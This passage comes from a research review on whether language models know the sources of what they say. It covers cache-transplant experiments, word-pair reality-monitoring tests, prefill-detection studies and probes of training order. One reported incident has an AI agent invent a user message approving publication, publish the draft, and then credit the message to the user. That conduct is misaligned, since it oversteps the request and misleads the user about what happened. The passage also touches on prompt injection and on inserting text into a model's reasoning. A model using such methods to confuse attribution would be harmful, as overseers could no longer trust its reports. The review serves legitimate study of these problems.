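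On a third dataset, MIMIR, the signal disappeared, with an AUROC between 0.485 and 0.552 across three models and two tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute this to MIMIR's seen and unseen texts coming from different collections. But Duan and colleagues, who created MIMIR, took both from the same sources within the Pile, a large public training set, using its existing split into training and test data. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) also describes the texts as randomly shuffled before the split. And if the two groups had come from different collections, they should have been easier for a classifier to tell apart.

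The simplest explanation is that the signal vanished because the age difference did. But the Pile's division records what the Pythia models trained on, and Yu and colleagues tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Those models might have trained on both halves of the Wikipedia text, leaving no difference in exposure to find. The collapse is what one would expect if the method detects age, but it doesn't prove this.

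A fair test needs a model with known training data, and seen and unseen texts that differ only in whether the model trained on them. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tests existing methods for detecting training texts this way, using a Pythia model partway through training to compare texts it had already processed with texts due later. Classifiers without access to the model could not tell the two groups apart. None of the methods with access scored significantly above chance on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The with-and-without comparison has not yet been tested this way.

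Training still leaves traces of a text. Maini and colleagues combined weak evidence from 1,000 passages to tell whether a model had trained on a whole dataset, with no false positives in their tests. Single passages are much harder to detect. A model usually processes each one about once among billions or trillions of tokens, and Duan and colleagues found that detection improved as models made more passes over their training data. Seen and unseen text also overlap. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in MIMIR's unseen Wikipedia passages occurred somewhere in the training data.

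### How a model answers the question "where did you get that?"

A source report comes from the model itself, so it raises a different problem from the one a probe raises. The simplest way for a model to produce such a report would be to process the document again. Afendulev and colleagues tested whether models do this when asked for a source, using the fact that a model stores more about a conversation than the words in it.

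At every layer, a model computes two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to decide how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds up the values with those weights:

$$\text{information retrieved} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of earlier token $i$, and the weight $a_i$ is larger when that token's key better matches the current token's query. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

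A token's entry in the cache depends on everything before it, so the cache stores different numbers for the question "What is the capital of France?" after a sentence about Paris than after one about snow. Researchers can therefore replace the document while keeping the question's stored state, or change that state without changing any of the text.

Afendulev and colleagues used 155 simple facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and the authors of books. They gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question, with an instruction to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted what they knew. After the model answered, they asked it to name the source as either "context" or "knowledge". For the capital of France, the expected results were:

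| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

A model that named the document whenever there was one would get the last two rows wrong. A model could produce the right reports in at least three ways. After answering "Tokyo", it might read the document again and find "Tokyo" there. It might compare "Tokyo" with its trained knowledge and infer that the answer must have come from the document. Or it might rely on a trace left in the cache while it was answering.

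To test rereading, the researchers let each model read the Tokyo sentence and answer "Tokyo". They then either deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with the sentence about Canada before asking for the source. All four models still reported "context" every time. After the replacement, they could quote the sentence about Canada, so they had access to it. When a model had answered "Paris" from memory and the researchers then inserted a document giving Paris as the capital, the model still reported "knowledge".

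In the next experiment, the researchers moved the trace between two runs in which the model had answered "Paris". In the first run, the model had read that Paris is the capital, and in the second, it had read about snow. The researchers copied the cache for the question and answer from the first run into the second. The second run's document, question and answer stayed the same, but the model's report changed from "knowledge" to "context". Copying in the other direction changed "context" to "knowledge". The report matched the run that the cache came from in 100% of cases, in all four models. When the researchers copied a cache from a run with the same kind of document, no report changed.

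This also counts against the idea that models judge the answer by comparing it with what they know. The answer was "Paris" before and after the transplant, so the comparison should have given the same result both times. Rereading and comparison could still help form the trace, but neither alone can explain the reports.

Much of the trace seems to exist before the model has written its answer. In three of the four models, transplanting only the question's cache changed 75% to 100% of reports, while transplanting only the answer's cache changed 0% to 3%. In the larger OLMo model, transplanting the question's cache changed 100% of reports in one direction but 30% in the other, and only transplanting both caches together changed every report in both directions.

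### Changing the trace directly

The researchers then looked for a common pattern in these traces. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the values stored in runs with a supporting document and in runs with an irrelevant one. They could add the resulting direction to the stored values of any finished answer to push the model's report towards "context", or subtract it to push the report towards "knowledge". They calculated the directions from some kinds of fact and tested them on others. For example, they tested a direction based partly on capitals on painters and composers.

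In the two smaller models, this steering reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports across all four kinds of document. Steering with random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. In the main cases that Afendulev and colleagues checked, the model could still repeat its answer and quote the document afterwards, so the steering hadn't simply disrupted its memory of the conversation.

Those figures come from an edit three times as large as the average natural difference. An edit of the natural size reversed between 0% and 43% of reports, depending on the model and the document. So steering alone doesn't establish whether models ordinarily rely on this pattern or only respond to an exaggerated version of it.

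A more careful experiment suggests that the models do rely on it. The researchers took two runs with the same answer and exchanged only the parts of their keys and values that lay along the directions, at their actual sizes. This reversed 97.9% of reports in the smaller OLMo model and 100% in the smaller Qwen model. When they transplanted the whole cache except for those parts, only 1.1% and 0% of reports changed. When they instead held back a different part of the cache, chosen to account for about as much of the difference between runs, 100% and 94.7% of reports changed. On these questions, a small part of the cache carries nearly all of the information behind the report.

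The transplants also worked with longer, more natural text. When Afendulev and colleagues repeated them with Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the transplanted cache. Editing the document afterwards again made almost no difference.

### Evidence available and evidence used

These percentages don't measure the accuracy of source reports. Before editing anything, the researchers discarded runs in which the model's answer or report differed from the expected one. They usually kept 92% to 100% of runs, but only 81% to 82% for the smaller OLMo model with irrelevant facts, where it often refused to answer. Discarding runs was sensible for studying what changes a report, but it means every experiment began with a report that looked right. The conversations were also under 300 tokens long, and the source question always had the same wording and two possible answers. A real user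 might ask about a long reply that combines several documents with things the model already knew.

It is unclear whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that the document contained an answer. In the main experiments, the supporting document always contained an answer and was presumably also used, so the two can't be separated. The timing of the trace doesn't separate them either. Much of it forms while the model processes the question, when it could reflect either that the document is relevant or that the model is already set to rely on it.

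Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate whether a document is available from whether the model uses it by keeping the Tokyo document and changing the instruction. The model answered "Tokyo" when told to follow the document and "Paris" when told the document might be wrong, so it used the document only in the first case, though it was available in both. They calculated a new direction from this contrast and subtracted it from the stored values of answers taken from false documents. Subtracting it changed the model's report of the answer's source to "knowledge" in 72.1% of cases for the smaller OLMo model and in all cases for the smaller Qwen model.

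That is some evidence for a record of use, but the two runs also gave different answers, so the direction may partly encode which answer the model gave, "Tokyo" or "Paris". Only 48% of the facts for OLMo and 78% for Qwen produced the answers and reports that the comparison needed. The researchers leave the question open.

The distinction between prompt and training matters most when the document and the model's memory agree. A model that reads "The capital of France is Paris" reports "context" as its source, but it would have answered "Paris" without the document, so deleting the document wouldn't reveal which source it used. Likewise, if the port authority's page and the training text both name Reuter, a model may credit the page just because the name appears there. The user couldn't tell from that report whether the model would have followed a page that named Lind instead.

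## Can a model tell its own words from the user's?

In a conversation with a model, the surrounding software labels each message as the user's, the model's own, or the output of a tool such as a search engine. The model can use these labels to tell whose words it is processing, but they may not be enough.

Role labels give a model only limited help in telling its own words from the user's. The model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens, and the labels are just a few more tokens in it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) trained probes to read a passage's role from a model's activations and found that the role they read depended more on how the passage sounded than on its label.

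A label also shows who wrote a message, but not where its content came from. Suppose a model says, based on its training, that Jonas Reuter chairs the port authority, and the user replies, "Then write to Reuter." The user is only repeating the name the model supplied. A model that overlooks this will treat its own guess as confirmed and rely on it in the letter and whatever follows.

Sometimes the mistake is cruder, and a model attributes its own message to the user. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), by the programmer Gareth Dwyer, describes one case. Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for the five worst errors in a draft article. It listed five typos, wrote a message saying that they were intentional and telling itself to publish the draft, and then published it. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

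*Edward James Young's Shortform* reports similar invented messages with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 while the agent was monitoring training runs unattended. When another user in the same discussion objected to an invented message, the model disregarded the message. The model may simply have accepted the user's word, so this doesn't show that it could identify the message's true source.

The model may not be at fault. Dwyer at first suspected that the surrounding software was labelling the model's text as the user's, in which case the model was correctly reading a false label. But other people reported similar problems with other models and interfaces. Dwyer (2026) later noted in *Claude mixes up who said what* that the problem seems to occur when a conversation nears the maximum length a model can process. These anecdotes can't settle the cause, whereas in an experiment researchers at least know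 who supplied each word.

### The word-pair test

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models a version of the word-pair task that psychologists use with people. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, and Llama 4, which has more parameters in total but uses only some of them for each token.

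In half of the trials, the model received a complete pair, such as "needle" and "pin", and had to copy the second word. In the other half, it received only "needle" and had to supply a second word itself. In all trials, it also had to judge whether the second word was "external" or "internal" and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. Because the model wrote the second word in both cases, it could not identify the source just by finding the word in its own output. It had to determine whether the user had given it the word first.

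When the source question came straight after the pair, all six models identified their own words 100% of the time. But the pair was only a few lines back, and a model that always answered "internal" would also have scored 100%. Words supplied by the user are a better test. With each step in a separate message, Llama 3.3 identified 100% of them, but the standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma identified only 47.9%.

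Some errors began before the model was asked about a word's source, when it wrote a different word instead of copying the one it had received. Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination. If the user supplies "pin" and the model writes "thread", then "thread" is the model's own word, so "internal" is arguably a fair answer, though it counts as a mistake. In the immediate test, misreading a word was the strongest predictor of getting its source wrong.

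Miscopying doesn't explain all the errors about source, though. The same Gemma model miscopied 63.2% of supplied words when it did all the steps in one reply and 10.4% when the steps came in separate messages, yet its source judgements were worse with separate messages. Among the words it copied correctly, it identified all 53 as supplied in the one-reply version, but only 53.5% of 129 in the separate-message version.

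### After a delay

In a second experiment, the models worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before answering any source questions. The "delay" was more text in the same conversation, not more time. Ranjan and colleagues ran this 4,800 times and gave the model feedback on each answer in half of the runs.

| Source judged correctly | Own words | Supplied words |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% |
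| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| All runs | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. The models seem to have remembered the user's words better than their own, and Ranjan and colleagues say the source-monitoring framework predicts this, since perceived items should carry more sensory and contextual detail. A simpler explanation is that the models tend to answer "external", which would make them do well on the user's words and badly on their own even if they couldn't tell the two apart.

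Psychologists separate such a leaning from real discrimination with a measure called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of its own words that the model calls its own, and $F$ is the share of supplied words that it wrongly calls its own. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that answers "internal" for 30% of both kinds of word will correctly label 30% of its own words and 70% of the supplied ones, and its $d'$ will be zero.

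Without feedback, most of the models had a $d'$ near zero. One of the larger Gemma versions got all its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with an average $d'$ of 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. A $d'$ of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct on both kinds of word if the model favours neither answer. The overall figures of 47.6% and 66.4% don't reflect any one model's performance, because they combine one model that could do the task with several that could barely do it.

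Misread words no longer explained much of the problem. Without feedback, models identified 79.1% of the supplied words they had copied correctly and 67.9% of those they had not. The 79.1% is still far below the near-perfect accuracy most models reached on correctly copied words in the immediate test.

These failures are surprising because a person reading the transcript could answer every question by looking back. One possible technical reason is that the longer runs exceeded the maximum context length, which Ranjan and colleagues left at the default of the software that ran the models. The earliest pairs would then have dropped out of the input, and the models could not have looked back at them.

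### What feedback did

Each new item began with feedback on whether the model's last answer was right. This made the models better at identifying their own words and worse at identifying supplied ones, which mostly removed the leaning towards "external". It also multiplied the odds of misreading by 3.7, even though the feedback in the first phase was about whether the models had copied each word correctly. The extra text may have contributed, since models tend to perform worse in longer contexts.

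The standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma had the strangest result. With feedback, its $d'$ after 10 pairs was −0.95, meaning it tended to call its own words "external" and the user's words "internal". A model that couldn't tell them apart would score about zero, so this one still distinguished them to some extent but swapped the labels. Ranjan and colleagues studied only the models' outputs, so they can't say why this happened.

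Confidence also stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones after the delay. In the immediate test, models were more confident when they were right. After the delay, the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers in the same run was 0.001 points on the six-point scale. This average combines two small opposite effects, since confidence was 0.06 points higher for right answers without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it. The ratings varied far more by model than by any other factor, and they seem mainly to reflect each model's habits in using the scale. Being told only "right" or "wrong" gives a model little help in working out which of its answers are doubtful.

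In Llama 3.3, accuracy and confidence moved in opposite directions. With feedback, its $d'$ after 10 pairs rose to 2.28, but its confidence ratings separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.34, which is worse than guessing. The low AUROC came from a difference in confidence between the two kinds of word. For supplied words alone, feedback strengthened the link between confidence and accuracy.

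### Comparison with people

Ranjan and colleagues took their word pairs from an earlier experiment with people, so the models can be roughly compared with humans. People in such studies perform well above chance but far from perfectly. Several models did better than that in the immediate test, and most did much worse after the delay. Because the number of trials and other details differed, the comparison indicates only the direction of any difference, not its size.

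Some of the models' errors resemble people's. People also tend to credit their own words to the outside world, and in the earlier experiment they were about equally certain of correct and incorrect judgements about words they had imagined. Related words encourage false memories in people, because a related word comes to mind so easily that it leaves little memory of effort. But in the immediate test, related words made models slightly less likely to miscopy a word, presumably because a related word is closer to what the model would have predicted anyway.

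All six models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and small by the standards of late 2026. Llama 4 did poorly despite its size, so Ranjan and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how much of a network is active at once. Six models from two families are too few to establish this, and the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

### Words placed in a model's mouth

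Researchers can also test larger models by prefilling, or writing part of the model's reply for it. The inserted words carry the model's own label, so the model can't use the label to tell that someone else wrote them.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically answered that they had not meant to say it.

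A model could do this in two ways. It could process the sentence again and work out that "bread" was an unlikely answer. Or it could draw on activations from before the answer, which already contained a prediction of what it was about to say. Lindsey calls this prediction the model's intention.

To find out which, Lindsey made a pattern of activations for the concept of bread by taking the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations after the same request about other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to the activations for the original sentence, before the forced answer. Although the visible conversation was unchanged, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. In some cases it claimed to have meant it and made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

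Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random sentence-word pairs. Adding the matching concept reduced disowning more than adding an unrelated one. Adding the matching concept after the forced answer, while the model processed the question about that answer, had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to rely on its earlier activations, much as a model relies on the cached trace when it reports whether an answer came from a document. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker in many other Claude models.

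This resembles the "it had to be you" effect in people. But the experiment doesn't show that the model keeps a record of having written something. Lindsey proposes that the model compares the word with what it was likely to say. This check would catch "bread" after an unrelated sentence, but it would accept an inserted word that fitted well, and it might reject a surprising word that the model had chosen.

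The activations may not always be available to check. Some reasoning models work through a problem in text that the user doesn't see, and Young points out that developers commonly delete this text from the context when the user sends a new message. The model then has its earlier answer but not the working that led to it. According to Anthropic's documentation, its more recent Opus and Sonnet models keep the working by default.

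Much of the later debate concerns a related experiment, in which Lindsey told the model that the researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials. Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results:

- *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that large open models could detect an injection but tended to guess at its content.
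- *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could detect concepts injected earlier in the conversation, though this depended strongly on the prompt.
- *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure.
- *Introspection or entropy?*, which covers 14 open models, argues that injections merely shift yes-or-no answers by an amount that depends on how confident the model was beforehand.

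None of them repeats the prefilled-word experiment. The last criticism could apply to it too, since "Did you mean to say that?" is close to a yes-or-no question. But the result depended heavily on which concept Lindsey added and when, and a general push towards "yes" should not. The better reason for caution is that the result comes from one company's models and very few prompts.

### Recognising longer insertions

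A model can easily identify a single odd word as not its own, so Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested longer and more plausible insertions in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept those where a model gave the same answer across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or an earlier reply, and asked the model whether any of the text attributed to it had come from elsewhere.

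Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of insertions that argued against its usual choice, depending on their position. It never flagged an unaltered conversation. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning, so the lower figures partly reflect a tendency to avoid answering "not me". Warning models in advance also increased detection, but it caused more false alarms.

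Models often returned to their usual choice without flagging the insertion. Opus 4.5 did so in 28% of cases when the inserted text was an earlier reply. A model with a stable preference for indie games may restate it whoever wrote the earlier text, so these cases are not clear evidence that models use source information without reporting it. Wang and colleagues found that returning to the usual choice depended mainly on which option the insertion favoured.

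Style had more influence on whether models recognised an insertion. Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often when another model had rephrased it, and less often when it imitated their own replies. The source-monitoring framework predicts this pattern.

Some of the clues the models used had nothing to do with authorship. In one test, the researchers' software had added hidden formatting tags to replies by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Opus 4.5 gave the tags as a reason for its judgement, and removing them changed the results. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to label programming work as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 labelled nearly all the programming work it saw as not its own, including most of the work it had done successfully.

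In a better-controlled test, every model saw the same conversations, with only some replies replaced. Opus 4.6 distinguished original from replaced replies with an AUROC of 0.80, the best of 14 models. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned a replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

### When a suggestion becomes an instruction

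Source errors can outlast a conversation if an assistant saves notes for later sessions. Suppose an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches and the user changes the subject. If the assistant writes down only "decline sales pitches", it may later mistake its own suggestion for the user's instruction.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested agents on pairs of matched histories. The user accepted a suggestion in one history and ignored it in the other. An agent passed a pair only if it acted on the accepted suggestion and asked before acting on the ignored one. Even with the complete history, agents based on four models passed 3% to 14% of the pairs.

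That score alone doesn't show that the agents confused their own words with the user's, because an agent that always asked first would score zero. A more direct measure is how often agents carried out a suggestion that the user had ignored. An agent using a Qwen model and a common memory system did so in 26% of cases. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the suggestions to its memory, the figure rose to 53%, because the memory didn't record whether the user had accepted them.

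Recording the user's response alongside the suggestion raised the share of pairs passed from 9% to 34% for agents based on Qwen and from 7% to 41% for those based on DeepSeek, but agents based on Gemini stayed near zero. Even with a written record of what the user had accepted, most agents failed to act on it correctly in most pairs.

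## Does training leave a record of when and where a fact was learned?

A model can't look back at its training as it can at a conversation, so any record of when or where it learned a fact has to be in its parameters.

To look for such a record, researchers need a model that learned things in a known order. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) made one by fine-tuning (further training) Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They divided the people among six sets and trained the model on one set at a time, with five passes over each. They replaced every name with an invented one so that the model couldn't rely on its pretraining. In some runs this was a random string such as "sjdhf", and in others a phrase such as "prickly cyan mouse". One item asked when "sjdhf" was born and gave the answer "1st century BC".

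### Six sets in a line

After this training, the researchers asked about each name using a question format that had not appeared in it, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded the model's activations at the last token. They averaged these activations over all the names in each set, which gave six points, $c_1$ to $c_6$. They then drew an axis from $c_1$ to $c_6$, averaged over several runs and prompts, and measured how far along it each point lay. The six points lay in the order of training, on a nearly straight line.

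Choosing that axis puts the first and last sets at opposite ends, but it doesn't fix the order of the other four, which would be correct by chance one time in 24. The order was correct in all four runs that the researchers plotted, each with its own invented names. An axis drawn from only the fifth and sixth sets also ordered all six correctly, but axes between neighbouring early sets misplaced a few points.

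Averages can line up even if the individual names overlap heavily, so the researchers also trained probes to tell names in the first set from names in the last. On names the probes had not trained on, accuracy was over 90% for the random strings and about 80% for the more natural phrases, compared with 50% for guessing. Sets closer together in training were harder to separate, especially early ones, much as people struggle to tell the ages of older memories apart. Accuracy fell to 50% when the model had trained on all the sets mixed together from the start.

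A model can also learn to report the stage of training in which it saw a name. The researchers fine-tuned a model on two datasets in turn, then trained it to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" for some of the names. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the remaining names. The model needed special training to report the stage, and nobody has shown that models use this information when answering ordinary questions.

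To test whether the probes were only detecting that the model was more confident about recent names, the researchers matched early and late names on seven measures of the model's output, including its confidence. They separately matched names on six measures of the size and spread of its activations. At most token positions, probes trained on the matched names did about as well as probes trained on random samples of the same size. The main result also held for three Qwen2.5 models and for Llama-3.1-8B, where probes reached about 85%, and it did not depend on repeating the same text.

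### Why "recency" doesn't quite describe it

A name's position on the axis seems to depend only partly on how recently the model trained on it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the effect of recency by training the model on one of the six sets again as a seventh stage. The average for that set moved to the most recent end, so the axis does not record when the model first trained on a name. But sets that had originally come after the repeated one sometimes moved with it and ended up in reverse order, although the model had not trained on them again.

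The amount of training also matters. When one stage lasted 15 passes instead of five, its average moved further towards the recent end. The six sets stayed in order, but the researchers expect that a large enough difference in training would make a set the model trained on for a long time look newer than one it trained on briefly afterwards.

Names the model had never trained on fell at the other end of the axis. An axis built only from the difference between seen and unseen names also put the six sets in order. The signal may therefore reflect how familiar a name is as well as when the model last trained on it.

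The result hardest to explain by recency came from a different seventh stage, in which the model made 30 passes through all six sets shuffled together. The model had now trained on every name equally recently, and nothing rewarded it for keeping the sets apart. The probe's accuracy at telling the first set from the last fell to about 63% for the random strings, still above the 50% expected by chance, and the averages stayed in their original order.

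Perhaps the axis reflects the average time of all the occasions on which the model trained on a name. After $k$ mixed passes, the difference between the average times for two sets would be:

$$\text{remaining difference} = \frac{5}{5+k} \times \text{original difference}$$

It would shrink to a third of its original size after 10 passes and a seventh after 30. Yet probe accuracy hardly changed after the first few passes, which doesn't fit this account easily either. The researchers suggest that the signal survives because nothing in training pushes the model to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with prediction. They don't determine exactly what the axis measures.

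The signal also seems to be tied more to names than to facts. In another test, every name appeared in both training stages, but with different questions, such as date of birth in one stage and occupation in the other. Probes could tell which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased even that signal. In the port authority example, a model might have some trace of when it last trained on text about Marta Lind, but almost none of when it learned that she was chair.

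### Order in real pretraining

Fine-tuning on six separate blocks is very unlike pretraining, in which developers usually shuffle the documents. But the axes from different runs were roughly parallel, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspected that the direction already existed in the pretrained model. Such a direction could improve a model's predictions if texts on the same topic came close together in training, because the model could then favour what it had learned recently. Random shuffling would remove that benefit, so the direction's origin remains unexplained.

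Full-scale pretraining leaves a faint trace of the order in which a model processed its training texts. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted to give developers a way to prove that someone else's model derives from theirs. They compared the probabilities that open Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, gave to their training texts with the order of those texts in training. Later texts tended to have slightly higher probabilities.

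The correlation between training order and the probability the model assigned to each text was only 0.001 to 0.1. Even at 0.1, training order would account for about 1% of the variation between texts, so the probability of a single text reveals almost nothing about when the model trained on it. But the pattern was clear across hundreds of thousands of texts, and it strongly suggested that one Pythia model had trained on a different version of the data than its documentation described. For one OLMo model, the order of the first pass was still detectable after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens.

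*Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models, had found that training order made little difference to which passages a model could reproduce word for word. Both results can be true, since a test of exact recall could easily miss an effect this small. Neither paper examined activations, so it is still unknown whether the axis from the fine-tuning experiments can recover the order of pretraining data.

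It can be hard to tell whether a model was trained on a piece of information at all. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters on invented biographies until it answered all 384 sampled training questions correctly. A classifier then used the model's activations to predict whether a question was about biographies in the training data, biographies outside it, or both. The classifier was right 67% to 69% of the time overall, but only about half the time for questions about both.

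### Three different dates

Suppose a model did have a perfect record of its training order. It would still know only when it had trained on a text, which is different from when someone wrote the text and from when the fact in it held. Shuffling breaks any link between the order of training and the other two dates. In the port authority example, the training data might include these three texts:

| Text | Place in training | Written | When the fact held |
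|---|---|---|---|
| News report that Reuter has become chair | Last day | 2016 | 2016 to 2023 |
| News report that Lind has replaced Reuter | First day | 2023 | Since 2023 |
| History of the port, naming Ines Falk as chair in 1998 | Halfway through | 2024 | 1994 to 2002 |

A correct answer requires two facts: Lind took over in 2023, and nobody has replaced her since. A model that gave the answer it had learned most recently would name Reuter. Recording when each text was written wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the newest text is about Falk.

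Web data often comes with another date, the day a program downloaded the page. *TiMoE* (2025) sorted web text from 2013 to 2024 into six periods by download date and trained a separate model on each. According to the paper, this date often differs from when someone wrote the page, so the data for each period may include older text.

### Training in date order

Developers could bring the dates closer together by not shuffling the training data. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small models from scratch on the same records about invented people, either in chronological order or shuffled. Each person had 1,000 records, with a birthday that stayed the same and an employer that changed about ten times between 2000 and 2024. In some versions, every record began with its year, as in "In 2010, John Ivy Bi...", and in others, half or none did.

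When every record included a year, the models trained on shuffled data could answer questions about any year in the data, even during their first pass through it. The models trained in chronological order mostly retained what they had just learned and forgot earlier years. The same cycle repeated when the data started again from 2000.

To explain the difference, Zhao and Zhu calculated how much the year helps a model predict a detail such as an employer within a stretch of training data:

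$$R = H(V \mid I) - H(V \mid I, Y)$$

Here $I$ is the person and the kind of detail, $Y$ is the year, $V$ is the value to predict, and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose a shuffled stretch mentions two employers for the same person equally often, each in different years. Without the year, the model has one bit of uncertainty about the employer. Knowing the year removes that uncertainty, so $R$ is 1. In a chronological stretch, the person usually has the same employer throughout, so knowing the year removes no uncertainty and $R$ is 0.

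In the actual data, the year improved prediction by 0.69 bits per record when the records were shuffled and by at most 0.01 bits when they were in chronological order. The model trained in chronological order still processed the year in a question, but gave it little weight. This supports the earlier point that training rewards a model for linking facts to dates only when the dates help it predict the next word. The shuffled model therefore learned when facts held from the years given in the text, not from a memory of when it had trained on them.

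Chronological training instead leads a model to give the latest value when a question has no date, and changing or adding a fact later took 27% to 58% fewer training steps. Zhao and Zhu therefore shuffled older records but kept recent ones in order, which produced a small model that did well on both past and current facts. They then trained Gemma-2-9B, a much larger existing model, further in the same way. Its accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%, though much of that gain may come from training on the relevant records again.

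In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained models on text together with its timestamp. This improved the models' memory for facts from the training period and made their confidence more accurate for facts from later periods, which they had not seen.

### Teaching a model to cite its training

Developers can also put a text's source into the training data, as in source-aware training. Khalifa and colleagues tested this method on 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people. They made an identifier for each document from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" for Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston. A model with 1.1 billion parameters first trained on all the documents and their identifiers. It then practised answering questions and citing the right identifier for half of the documents.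 The researchers used the other half to test whether it could cite documents it had never practised citing.

Placing the identifier once, at the beginning or end of each document, worked poorly. An identifier at the end teaches the model to predict it from the whole document, but a question concerns only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better, but it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another successful method kept a single identifier at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document after its answer until it reached the identifier. This made every answer longer.

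The model also had to train on each document with its sentences in several different orders. Copying facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations. Documents with more facts were harder to cite. The model could choose only from real identifiers, so the experiment did not test whether it would invent one.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the idea on real documents, using their titles as identifiers. They continued training Qwen2.5 models on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents that the models could not have seen before. In one version, they added the title at the end of each passage. In another, which they call active indexing, they also generated questions that named a document and asked about its contents, along with answers that combined several documents and cited each one. This added about seven times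 as much text as the original documents contained.

The table gives the percentage of citations that were correct, for the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025:

| Documents | Qwen, citation practice only | Qwen, titles added | Qwen, active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
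| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | Not tested |

Neither adding titles nor repeating them after every fact helped much, although repeating them had worked on invented biographies. Real questions often paraphrase a document or combine several facts from it. Wikipedia is a partial exception because its titles are easy to guess, since an article about a person is usually titled with that person's name. GPT-4.1 answered the science questions far more accurately than Qwen but got none of the citations right. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1 because it could write anything, while Qwen could choose only from real titles in the collection.

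In a separate test on the invented documents, the model got better at recalling titles without getting better at citing them. More passes through the text with added titles raised its accuracy at naming a complete document from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its accuracy at naming the document behind one of its own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%. The model seems to have relied on more than similar wording, because about 40% of its citations were still correct when many other titles resembled the question and answer more closely than the right one did. Citations also improved with model size, up to 14 billion parameters, and with more generated text.

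A correct citation may not identify the source from which the model learned the fact. For Wikipedia and web pages, Huang and colleagues counted a citation as correct if the document supported the claim, but the model might have learned the same fact from many other pages in pretraining. A supporting document helps a reader check the answer, but it is good evidence of where the model learned the fact only for the invented material, because those facts appear nowhere else.

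### Learning which sources to trust

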